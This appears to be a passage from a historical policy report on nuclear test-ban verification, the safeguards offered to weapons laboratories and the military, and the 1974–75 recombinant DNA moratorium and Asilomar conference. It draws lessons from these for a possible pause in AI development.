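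These formulas come from later decades, and negotiators in 1960 had much worse ones. The example also assumes that the cavity already exists. In salt, it would have to be a sphere at least 86 metres across. Dissolving that much salt with water might take a year and would produce an enormous amount of brine, which would be hard to hide.

### Bargaining over a number

Nobody could inspect every unexplained tremor, so the United States tried to reduce the number that needed inspection by leaving small tests out of the ban. In February 1960 it proposed banning underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which American officials equated with 19 or 20 kilotons. By the Kazakhstan formula, that magnitude corresponds to about 2.5 kilotons. The magnitude scales of 1960 may not match later ones exactly, but the proposal would probably have banned much smaller Soviet tests than American officials believed.

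American officials then settled on inspecting a fifth of the unidentified tremors above the threshold, or about 20 a year. If inspectors chose at random and always recognised a test site, a single secret test would have a 20 percent chance of discovery, and a series of five would have a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵). That might well deter a government that needed several tests to develop a weapon. Eisenhower wanted only a reasonable level of deterrence, but conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on a system without gaps. Brown, however, thought an inspection had a very small chance of finding anything.

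In July 1960 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year. The United States wanted more but lowered its demand over the next three years, first to as few as 12. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in late 1961. In 1962 Project Vela, a Pentagon research programme, found that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes than American analysts had assumed. Soviet negotiators argued that this finding made inspection unnecessary. The United States still wanted inspections but reduced its demand to between eight and ten.

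In a letter to Kennedy in December 1962, Khrushchev again offered two or three on-site inspections a year. He claimed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. Kennedy privately authorised his negotiators to settle for five. The United States soon lowered its demand to seven, but the Soviet side would not go above three.

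In the worked example, seven visits could have covered all the unexplained tremors as strong as an ordinary five-kiloton test, and three could have covered nearly half. Seven random visits would have had a 2 percent chance of detecting a muffled test, and three a 1 percent chance. Neither number would have done much about the kind of cheating that worried American critics most, unless inspectors had intelligence on where to look. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have produced a treaty, because other disagreements remained.

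### Inspectors as spies

Khrushchev feared that inspectors would expose his weakness, partly because spies among them might learn how many nuclear weapons the Soviet Union could actually deliver. His government had vastly exaggerated the number, according to the JFK Library. The Soviets had some grounds to suspect spying, since in January 1959 Eisenhower and his advisers listed getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union among their reasons for wanting an agreement.

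This made the dispute hard to solve with better instruments. In November 1962 the Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, suggested sealed automatic stations in place of foreign staff. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, was interested but did not believe that such stations could tell a test from an earthquake by themselves. Improved seismology could reduce the number of inspections Washington needed, but not to zero, and by the following summer Khrushchev would not allow any. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, report that Khrushchev told the Western negotiators on 15 July 1963 that even one inspection would help spies. He compared American assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon.

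### What the 1963 treaty did

Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors, because each country could watch for other kinds of tests from outside the other's borders. Khrushchev had rejected a partial ban for years but accepted the idea on 2 July 1963, and the negotiators agreed on a text in ten days. A partial ban also suited many in Washington. McNamara had told Kennedy a year earlier that it would let the United States keep testing underground without worrying that the Soviet Union would cheat.

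The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect on 10 October 1963. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris falls outside the testing country's borders.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and none after the treaty took effect. American atmospheric tests had released about 141 megatons, mostly between 1952 and 1962. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 US government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. But France and China did not sign. China carried out 23 atmospheric tests between 1964 and 1980, and France carried out 50 in the South Pacific.

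The treaty did little to slow weapons development. Underground testing continued for three more decades, and the United States averaged about 20 tests a year through the 1970s and 1980s. A 1974 agreement limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept developing new warheads. Kennedy had also hoped the treaty would discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, but China exploded its first bomb within 15 months of the signing.

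Kimball and Boese argue that the partial treaty delayed a complete ban, because people stopped protesting once the fallout declined. This is plausible, since fallout had made testing unpopular. But the dispute over inspections would probably have held up a complete ban for years anyway.

### Monitoring since then

Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the main technical problems of monitoring a complete ban were all known by 1963. Seismologists have since become better at dealing with them. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) has 321 planned stations, of which 170 record tremors and the rest detect the sound of explosions in the air and sea or sample the air for radioactive material. By February 2011, 264 of the stations were certified.

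The National Research Council estimates that distant stations can detect an ordinary underground explosion of about 200 tons (magnitude 3.8) anywhere in the world, a twenty-fifth of the Geneva experts' target. Stations within 1,600 kilometres can detect one of about 20 tons (magnitude 2.8). Only these nearer stations would detect the muffled five-kiloton test, at magnitude 3.1. Nearby stations also record rapid vibrations, which a cavity weakens by a factor of only about seven to ten. A group of seismologists advising the council concluded that countries of concern to the United States could not credibly hide muffled tests of one to ten kilotons.

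Very small tests can still go undetected, so a government that wants to ban all testing has to decide how much that matters. The CTBT would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious tremor, but only after it enters into force.

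## How weapons laboratories were brought to accept test bans

A president needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and during the Cold War many senators were reluctant to limit nuclear weapons against military advice. Burr and Montford judge that the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have doomed a test ban in 1963 by testifying against it. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore also had influence, because their physicists were among the very few people who could judge whether a warhead would work, and much of what they knew was secret. Kennedy and later Clinton therefore offered the military and the laboratories what officials called safeguards, which were promises of money, facilities and a way out of the treaty in exchange for their support.

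### What the laboratories feared

Livermore's director, the physicist Edward Teller, was a leading opponent of a test ban. In August 1958, shortly before Eisenhower announced the moratorium, Teller wanted McCone to lobby the president against it. McCone did not want a confrontation and asked his predecessor, Strauss, to go instead. In September Teller said that Livermore was especially interested in small battlefield weapons, and he looked for a way to keep testing them underground. Carson Mark, a weapon scientist at Los Alamos, disputed Teller's claim that a country could muffle an underground test.

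The laboratories also stood to lose people. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a history that Los Alamos published, reports that much of the laboratory's testing staff had moved to other work before the moratorium was a year old. The armed forces tried to prevent similar losses. The *Readiness Report* (1959) of the 4950th Test Group, an Air Force unit that supported nuclear tests, quotes orders to do nothing that would reduce the ability to test immediately after a moratorium. But Nevada's budget for test readiness later lapsed.

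A third fear was that designers would discover a fault in a weapon and be unable to test the repair. This happened within months.

### The hydronuclear experiments

Nuclear weapons contain ordinary explosives, which squeeze the nuclear material when the weapon goes off. Designers have to make sure that if an accident sets off these explosives, it does not cause a nuclear explosion. In June 1959, after re-analysing old test results, two Los Alamos designers warned that several weapons might not meet this requirement. Their warning cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service the year before. The military immediately halted production in some cases and tightly restricted how crews handled the weapons.

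Designers would normally have settled the question with a nuclear test. In August, Los Alamos proposed hydronuclear experiments instead. These use a weapon's ordinary explosives but far too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion in the usual sense. They produce at most a brief, very weak chain reaction, from which physicists can estimate how the complete weapon would behave in an accident.

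The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, insisted that his staff be confident that the president understood what they were doing. McCone assured Eisenhower that the nuclear energy released in any experiment would not exceed the energy of a pound of high explosive. That is about a ten-millionth of the five-kiloton underground explosion that the Geneva experts hoped to detect. In late December 1959, Eisenhower publicly reserved the right to continue laboratory experiments. Two days later, Bradbury received a message that Eisenhower had approved the series and that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

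Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments underground, beginning on 12 January 1960, and Livermore did fewer, in Nevada. The largest Los Alamos experiment released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive, about ten times more than any other at that laboratory.

The officials had a good case. The three powers had never defined a nuclear test, and nobody would ordinarily call an event this small a nuclear explosion. However, the United States made the decision alone and in secret. Officials had an announcement ready in case they needed one, but few people outside Los Alamos knew of the experiments until Kistiakowsky described them in his 1976 memoir. Washington probably would not have been as relaxed about similar Soviet work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, from August 1963, mentions the concern that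 the Soviet Union might have carried out very small tests without American knowledge.

The experiments probably made the stockpile safer. Los Alamos could modify one weapon because it happened to have fully tested a safer version before the moratorium. When a B-52 later crashed at Palomares, Spain, the ordinary explosives in two of its four bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimated that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the modification. Another weapon had no tested alternative, so its designers had to wait until testing resumed.

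Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble" during a moratorium. Los Alamos stood to gain from this conclusion, but the safety problem was real. The experiments also helped to rebuild the testing team. They kept weapons safe without full tests and gave skilled people a reason to stay, which later safeguards would also try to do.

### The price of the 1963 treaty

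The Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for a thorough study of American and Soviet weapons before any further commitments. In April 1963 they complained to McNamara that, as far as they knew, nobody had done one. Their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara* (1963) restates their objection that a complete ban was incompatible with national security unless it allowed tests too small to detect and provided adequate on-site verification.

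The Joint Chiefs of Staff could accept the Limited Test Ban Treaty because it still allowed underground testing. In their August 1963 statement, they judged that the Soviet Union was ahead in the largest weapons and that the treaty would prevent the United States from catching up. They also expected the Soviet Union to be able to close any American lead in small battlefield weapons by testing underground. But they thought secret Soviet tests would make little difference to the military balance, and they hoped the treaty would deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing. They worried most that "euphoria" in the West would make people unwilling to keep paying for defence. They supported the treaty provided the government adopted four safeguards.

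| What the Joint Chiefs asked for | What it committed the United States to |
|---|---|
| A "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests | Testing underground until 1992 |
| Modern laboratories that could attract and keep scientists | More money for the weapons laboratories |
| The ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly | Facilities in Nevada, Hawaii and Johnston Island, with ships, aircraft and dedicated staff, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion by 1993 |
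| Better monitoring of the treaty and of Soviet and Chinese nuclear work | A larger detection network, with plans for stations in Scandinavia, East Asia and the Southern Hemisphere |

Kennedy gave the Senate's leaders written assurances on 10 September. In *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study for Congress, Medalia (2009) credits these assurances with winning over the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and through him the Senate. The Senate approved the treaty two weeks later by 80 votes to 19. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation in Moscow, later called the Chiefs' terms a "high price".

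The first safeguard was the biggest concession, because it undid much of what the treaty might have done to slow weapons development. A Pentagon official told Congress in 1971 that without the tests since 1963, the new Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been only a fraction as effective against defended targets. The third safeguard turned out to matter less. The United States never resumed atmospheric testing, and the ability to do so seemed less important as underground tests proved useful. In 1976 President Ford reduced the commitment from prompt readiness to a "basic capability", and in 1993 Congress banned spending on it.

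### The 1992 moratorium and Clinton's six safeguards

With the Cold War over, Congress attached a nine-month moratorium on all American nuclear tests to a spending bill in 1992. President George H. W. Bush disliked the provision but signed the bill on 2 October. The United States had carried out its last nuclear test the month before. President Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993, 1994 and 1995.

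A complete halt ruled out a bargain like that of 1963, because the government could no longer offer the laboratories more underground tests. In 1993 Congress created the Stockpile Stewardship Program to preserve the laboratories' skills in other ways. Its scientists inspect ageing warheads, simulate explosions on computers and run experiments without nuclear explosions, while its engineers replace worn parts.

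Whether such work could replace testing was partly a technical question. JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, reported in August 1995 that the country could have high confidence in the warheads it intended to keep. It also found that very small tests would add little, which undercut officials who wanted the new treaty to allow them. Thorn and Westervelt had similarly written in 1987 that hydronuclear experiments contributed essentially nothing to the design of new modern weapons and could not show whether an existing weapon would perform properly.

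Clinton announced on 11 August 1995 that he would seek a treaty with a "zero-yield" standard, allowing no nuclear explosion of any size. This standard would probably have ruled out at least those hydronuclear experiments that set off a self-sustaining chain reaction. He made his support conditional on six safeguards, which included running the stewardship programme, maintaining modern laboratories, keeping a basic ability to resume testing, funding research on treaty monitoring and gathering intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes.

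The sixth safeguard set out how the United States could withdraw from the treaty. If the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer vouch for a type of warhead that they considered critical, they would take advice from the laboratory directors, the commander of strategic forces and the Nuclear Weapons Council, a body of senior defence and energy officials. They would then inform the president, who would consult Congress and be prepared to withdraw and test. The 1995 version applied if officials lost confidence in a warhead's "safety and reliability". Clinton changed the phrase to "safety or reliability" in 1997, so that a problem with either would be enough.

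A 1999 version, drafted for the Senate, made the procedure yearly. By 31 December the two secretaries would have to certify in writing whether the stockpile was safe and reliable. If they could not certify that it was, they would have to recommend whether to resume testing. Their report would include the directors' views and any minority opinions, which would make a worried director hard to ignore. This gave the laboratories continuing influence over whether the country stayed in the treaty, which may have mattered to them as much as the money.

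### What the stewardship money bought

The Clinton administration promised the laboratories about $4.5 billion a year for ten years. Congress provided more than that. By Medalia's count, it gave the programme $68.9 billion for fiscal years 1996 to 2008, an average of $5.3 billion a year before adjusting for inflation. This was slightly more than successive administrations requested, and the programme's budget grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year. The money paid for the world's largest laser, an X-ray machine that photographs imploding mock weapons, and a series of the world's most powerful computers.

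By 2009 the secretaries had told the president 13 times that the stockpile was safe and reliable without testing. Engineers were extending the life of the W76, a submarine missile warhead that was the most numerous in the stockpile. They stayed as close as possible to the original design, because small changes might affect how the warhead worked and they could not test the result.

Even so, people inside the programme complained that the government was not keeping its promises. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, warned in 2008 of a "brain drain" of experienced weapon designers and technicians. Los Alamos's director complained of rising costs and tight budgets, and Livermore's director complained of cuts to computer simulation. Officials who run a programme often ask for more money, so these complaints are weak evidence that the bargain was failing, but they show that people could dispute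 for years whether the government had kept it.

Medalia traces the disagreement to the wording of the safeguards, which set broad aims but no measure of success. Congress could promise a fixed budget, but a programme can spend $100 million without producing anything worth that much. A fixed budget would also leave no room for unexpected problems or new scientific opportunities.

### The Senate vote of 1999

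The bargain won the support of the military and the qualified support of the laboratory directors. Clinton said in 1995 that the directors had assured him stewardship could maintain the arsenal without tests. In 1999, however, they told senators that the programme was working so far but that they could not guarantee its success. General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified that the Chiefs supported ratification of the CTBT "with the safeguards package".

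Senator Joseph Biden argued that the Senate should write the six safeguards into its approval of the treaty, because Clinton's own promises could not bind later presidents. The Senate agreed unanimously, and even Jesse Helms, a leading opponent of the treaty, did not object to the safeguards. The Senate then rejected the treaty, which needed 67 votes and received 48, with 51 senators against and one voting "present". Only four Republicans voted for it, and no Democrat voted against it.

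Helms and his allies could accept the safeguards and still vote against the treaty because they objected to the ban itself. Opponents argued that only tests could prove the weapons worked, and that other countries could test in secret. More money for the laboratories resolved neither objection. In 1963, senators had worried mainly that the country would become less vigilant, which Kennedy could address with promises.

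### Was the bargain worth making?

Critics argue that the safeguards kept nuclear weapons development going under treaties meant to restrain it. Kimball and Boese write that the 1963 treaty merely drove weapons development underground, and that Kennedy accepted this in return for the Chiefs' support. The wording of the safeguards supports the critics, since both the 1963 and the 1995 versions include a promise to keep scientists working on programmes on which "continued progress in nuclear technology depends". Later suggestions went further. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed that the laboratories hold a contest every five years to design simpler warheads, and Medalia suggested building fewer than a dozen of each resulting design to keep the factories in practice.

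Defenders of the payments reply that the ban would not have happened without them. They are probably right about 1963, given how much the Senate relied on the Chiefs. Their case is weaker for the 1990s. Congress stopped the tests in 1992 and set up the stewardship programme only the following year, so it did not have to buy the laboratories' consent first. The programme may still have helped the moratorium to last, because without it each new doubt about an ageing warhead would have strengthened the case for a test.

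The results also favoured the laboratories. The 1999 safeguards never took effect, because the Senate had tied them to a treaty that it rejected, but the laboratories kept the stewardship programme they already had. The United States kept only a voluntary moratorium, which a president could end far more easily than a treaty commitment.

### The threat to resume testing since 2025

In October 2025 President Trump directed the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, a podcast on arms control, point out that the Energy Department, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so constantly in many ways. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, and others thought he meant missile tests. Later statements by the vice president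 and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant.

According to *Experts*, a Defense News report (Losey, 2025), specialists warned against explosive tests and agreed that other countries would follow and use the opportunity to catch up with American knowledge. The Bethe panel had reasoned similarly in 1958, when it concluded that a ban would preserve an American lead.

In late 2025, Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to Lederer's Associated Press report *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Trump accused Russia and China of already conducting tests, which both deny. In August 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any resumption could set off reciprocal tests and an arms race. By September, 179 countries had ratified the CTBT, but it was still not in force. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026),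 an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, attributes the new doubts about the voluntary moratorium to the Trump administration's approach. Russian officials likewise blame Washington because the treaty has not taken effect.

The United States' actions that autumn were more cautious than Trump's statement. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons laboratories, announced that it had set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. According to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026), the experiment imitated a muffled nuclear explosion, the kind of test that China is alleged to be conducting in secret. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026)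 reported that the administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits to nuclear sites. Visits that included test sites might help settle accusations that seismic stations cannot.

### What AI developers might ask for

An AI pause would also threaten people whose knowledge the government needs. In return for accepting it, their employers might demand safeguards like those that accompanied the test bans, although the details here are inference. In place of stockpile stewardship, a government could pay developers to test existing models, make them more secure and study how to control them. It could guarantee salaries so that researchers did not leave for countries or companies outside the pause. Developers would probably also want to keep their chips and engineering teams ready to resume training, and want the government to watch for secret training runs elsewhere.

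Compensation would be harder to arrange for AI companies than it was for the weapons laboratories. The laboratories depended on government money, so Congress could replace one kind of paid work with another. AI companies have investors and customers, and during a pause they could lose revenue and their lead over competitors. A government that wanted their consent might have to cover some of those losses. It could instead impose the pause by law and offer help afterwards, much as Congress did with nuclear tests in 1992 and 1993.

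Paid safety work might also keep AI capabilities advancing. Stewardship made weapon scientists better at their jobs, and Los Alamos's director told Congress in 2008 that it had let them tackle physics questions "that have plagued us for decades". Researchers who learn how a model works in order to control it may likewise learn how to build a stronger one. A contract would therefore need to specify which experiments it covered and how much computation they could use, as well as the budget.

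An AI agreement could also copy the yearly certification. Officials would decide whether the pause was still safe to continue, with written advice from developers, who would have a financial interest in recommending that it end. Medalia describes a possible check on hasty withdrawal from the CTBT, under which a president who wanted to leave would have to ask Congress at the same time to authorise specific tests. An AI agreement could similarly require anyone proposing to end the pause to name the training run they wanted to start and explain why it could not wait.

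## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the Asilomar conference

### An experiment that Berg gave up

Paul Berg of Stanford University stopped one of his own experiments more than two years before he asked other scientists to stop theirs. His laboratory studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz planned to join SV40 genes to a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, and put it into *E. coli* to make the copies of the genes she needed. She described the plan that June at a summer course on Long Island. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object because he feared that the bacteria, which live in the human gut, might spread cancer genes among people.

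Berg found the call outrageous at first. But he could not convince himself that the experiment was risk-free, or that he had the right to accept the risk for the people around him, so he halted it in December 1971, according to Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast from the Science History Institute. Accidental exposure was a reasonable worry because most early researchers in the field had trained as biochemists or molecular biologists and did not know how microbiologists avoid infecting themselves (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*). When Berg later tested his staff, all of them had antibodies to SV40, though none had fallen ill.

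Berg's laboratory missed a famous discovery because it stopped when other laboratories did not. In 1972 Mertz found that DNA cut with a particular enzyme was very easy to rejoin, but she never put her SV40 molecules into bacteria. Yi (2025) argues in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that the halt left an opening for Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who used the same method on bacterial DNA in 1973. Later that year they copied frog DNA in *E. coli* with John Morrow, another of Berg's students. Berg was upset when he learned of the frog experiment afterwards.

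Boyer described the first results in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a week-long scientific meeting in New Hampshire. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, those still present decided in about half an hour to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a committee on the problem, and to publish their request. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the director of NIH when it wrote its guidelines, calls this reaction unprecedented.

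The academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for one day in April 1974. By then other scientists were asking for the materials to do such experiments. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some were planning the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. His decision to hold back had not stopped anyone else, so the group decided to ask everyone to wait.

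### What the Berg letter asked

The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure. It asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment.

- **Type 1** meant making new self-copying plasmids that might carry genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into strains that did not already have them. It also meant combining resistance to several medically useful antibiotics on one plasmid, unless plasmids with that combination already existed in nature.
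- **Type 2** meant joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to plasmids, other viral DNA or anything else that copies itself. Berg's abandoned experiment belonged here.

The signers asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" any plan to join animal DNA to plasmids or to phages (viruses that infect bacteria), because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumour viruses. Scientists could therefore repeat the frog experiment without breaking the moratorium.

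The letter did not restrict joining harmless genes from different bacteria, and it did not mention plant DNA. Scientists could also go on studying tumour viruses by older methods. The closing paragraph asked scientists not to "initiate" the two types of experiment, which left it unclear whether they could finish work already under way. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, took the stricter view and pledged to stop Type 1 experiments he had already begun.

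The signers admitted that they had few data and were acting on possible dangers. They wanted the deferral to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or developed adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. They set no end date, but they asked for an international meeting early in 1975 and for an NIH committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.

### Who came to Asilomar

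The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) records 155 participants, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people doing or considering this research, and experts who could help judge its hazards. Soviet scientists attended, as did a few from companies such as Merck and General Electric. Journalists had to promise not to file stories until the meeting ended.

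The public had no representatives at the conference. Neither Mertz nor Pollack appears on the list of participants, and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris regretted the absence of ecologists. Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had more say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

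The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, as Grace (2015) points out in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the organisers left out ethics deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because such uses of the technique still seemed speculative. The programme did include a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the lawyers who spoke dealt mostly with liability and regulation.

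### How the statement passed

Watson had signed the letter, but he now wanted to end the moratorium without fixed categories of restricted work, and complained that nobody could measure the risks. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. The question was fair, but anyone else who wanted to resume the research would also have struggled to answer it, because scientists had learned little about the hazards in that time. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist, feared that detailed recommendations would become legislation.

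Some participants thought the proposals too lax. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wrote a one-man minority report asking scientists not to combine animal-virus DNA until they had safer organisms to carry it. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut bacteria, thought the proposals too strict. He asked members of the panel on plasmids to raise their hands if they had ever handled germs that could cause an epidemic, and they admitted they had little experience.

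Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted biological containment, which meant breeding weakened bacteria, plasmids and phages that could not survive outside the laboratory. That night a group of phage specialists stayed up and designed a safer phage on paper. Scientists who wanted to resume their experiments could now see how to, while more cautious colleagues could insist on developing the weakened organisms first.

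On the last evening, the lawyers explained how courts might hold scientists liable for an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a draft.

Berg had until noon the next day to get the provisional statement approved. Brenner suggested first testing opinion on a simple proposition, that work should go ahead with safeguards and "the pause is over". Nearly everyone agreed. The details caused far more disagreement, and Cohen protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. In the final show of hands, only four or five people voted against the statement. Watson, Lederberg and Cohen were among them, and Kourilsky and the geneticist Waclaw Szybalski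 later said they had also voted against it.

The agreement was weaker than one would assume from the vote. Participants approved an unfinished draft shortly before lunch, and the organisers then rewrote it, taking account of comments that arrived after the meeting. They left one undiscussed section out of the published version and put an outline for monitoring compliance in an appendix to their own report. But people who disagreed strongly about the size of the risks had accepted a common procedure for handling them.

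### Matching containment to risk

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the final version, is based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It describes four levels of containment. A *host* is the organism that receives the new DNA, and a *vector* is the plasmid or virus that carries it in.

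| Level | Main physical precautions | Host and vector |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, prompt disinfection, no eating or smoking | No special requirement |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, entry for staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Clearly less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
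| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

Berg's abandoned experiment shows how the scheme worked. The 1974 letter classed putting SV40 genes into *E. coli* as a Type 2 experiment, which scientists were to defer. The Asilomar statement allowed it under moderate containment, with a host and vector shown to grow poorly outside the laboratory. Researchers who used only a purified piece of the virus's DNA, and had shown that it did not make cells cancerous, could use an existing vector under moderate containment or a safer vector under low containment.

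Random fragments of monkey or human DNA needed the same containment as the whole virus, because they might include hidden viruses that could infect people. Frog DNA needed only low containment with the safest host and vector available.

Some experiments remained off limits at any containment level. Scientists were not to copy DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes. They were also not to grow more than ten litres of culture if the recombinant DNA could make a harmful product. The conference ended the moratorium but regulated more experiments than the letter had covered, including the frog experiment, which had previously needed only careful thought.

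NIH later turned this scheme into two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers. Biological containment ran from EK1, the standard K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. EK2 allowed only about one bacterium in 100 million to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 set the same limit and also required researchers to test the bacteria by feeding them to animals.

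Physical and biological containment multiply each other's effect. A single *E. coli* cell can grow into 100 billion in a day. If an EK2 culture of that size escaped, about 1,000 bacteria would survive. If physical barriers let out only one bacterium in every 100,000, a million would escape, with about a 1 percent chance that even one survived. The barrier figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, but it shows why laboratories needed stronger physical barriers when they used a host that was more likely to survive outside.

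### The NIH Guidelines and their relaxation

The new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH released its full Guidelines on 23 June 1976 and formally published them in July. They were strict at first and, as Berg and Singer recall, still prohibited certain lines of research.

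Much of the later reassurance came from work on *E. coli* K-12. At Asilomar, Anderson and a British colleague had presented experiments indicating that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb such evidence. In 1977 a conference at Falmouth concluded that there was no serious danger of K-12 turning into a harmful gut germ.

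Discoveries in basic biology also helped ease concerns about recombinant DNA. Researchers found that animal genes contain interruptions, which a cell must edit out of the gene's RNA copy before using it to make a protein. Bacterial genes largely lack these interruptions, so bacteria normally cannot make a working protein from an unaltered animal gene that has them. Researchers also learned that genes move between species in nature, which made laboratory transfers seem less strange.

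Even so, NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, more than three years after Asilomar. From 1979, it brought a wider range of people onto the advisory committee. By about 1982, local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight, and by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. Berg and Singer report that millions of experiments had been done by then without a documented hazard to public health.

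Scientists ended the moratorium when they had agreed on ways to contain the molecules, the second of the two conditions in the letter. Most of the evidence about the work's safety came later. Some of it could only have come later because, as Fredrickson notes, the experiments that scientists had put off as too dangerous were the ones that could show whether they were dangerous.

### When the moratorium ended

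The best end date is 27 February 1975, when the participants declared the pause over. That makes the moratorium seven months long. Later dates are also defensible because the conference did not allow all of the deferred work to resume. Some experiments stayed forbidden, and others had to wait for weakened hosts and vectors, which the organisers expected only "in the near future".

Historians describe Asilomar's effect on the moratorium differently. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says the participants endorsed it, while most accounts say they lifted it. Counting until the NIH Guidelines of June 1976 gives a pause of 23 months, but for most of that time scientists could do much of the research under interim rules.

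### Did everyone observe it?

Berg and Singer write that the moratorium was "universally observed". The National Library of Medicine uses the same two words, and Grace makes the same claim. None of them gives evidence alongside the claim, and Berg and Singer had organised the conference. The later writers may be relying on the organisers, so their agreement adds little.

There is some direct evidence of compliance. David Baltimore, one of the signers, set aside his own polio studies, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), and Curtiss announced his pledge to hundreds of colleagues. University scientists also had little to gain from a secret violation, because credit for a discovery depends on publishing it. This argument doesn't apply to military laboratories or to scientists who planned to publish the secret work later.

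Scientists in the same field broke other promises. NIH let Lewis share his hybrid viruses only with outside scientists who signed an agreement on precautions, and some of them broke it. After Asilomar, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules in the race to copy the insulin gene. No violation of the moratorium itself is known, but nobody inspected laboratories while it was in force, so one could have gone unnoticed.

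### Why scientists complied

The field was small enough that the leading researchers knew one another, and most of the people whose agreement mattered could fit into the chapel at Asilomar. Newcomers also depended on the leaders for enzymes and plasmids, so a scientist planning a forbidden experiment might have had to ask a signer for the materials. This advantage would not have lasted; Mertz thought a bright high-school student could use her simplified method.

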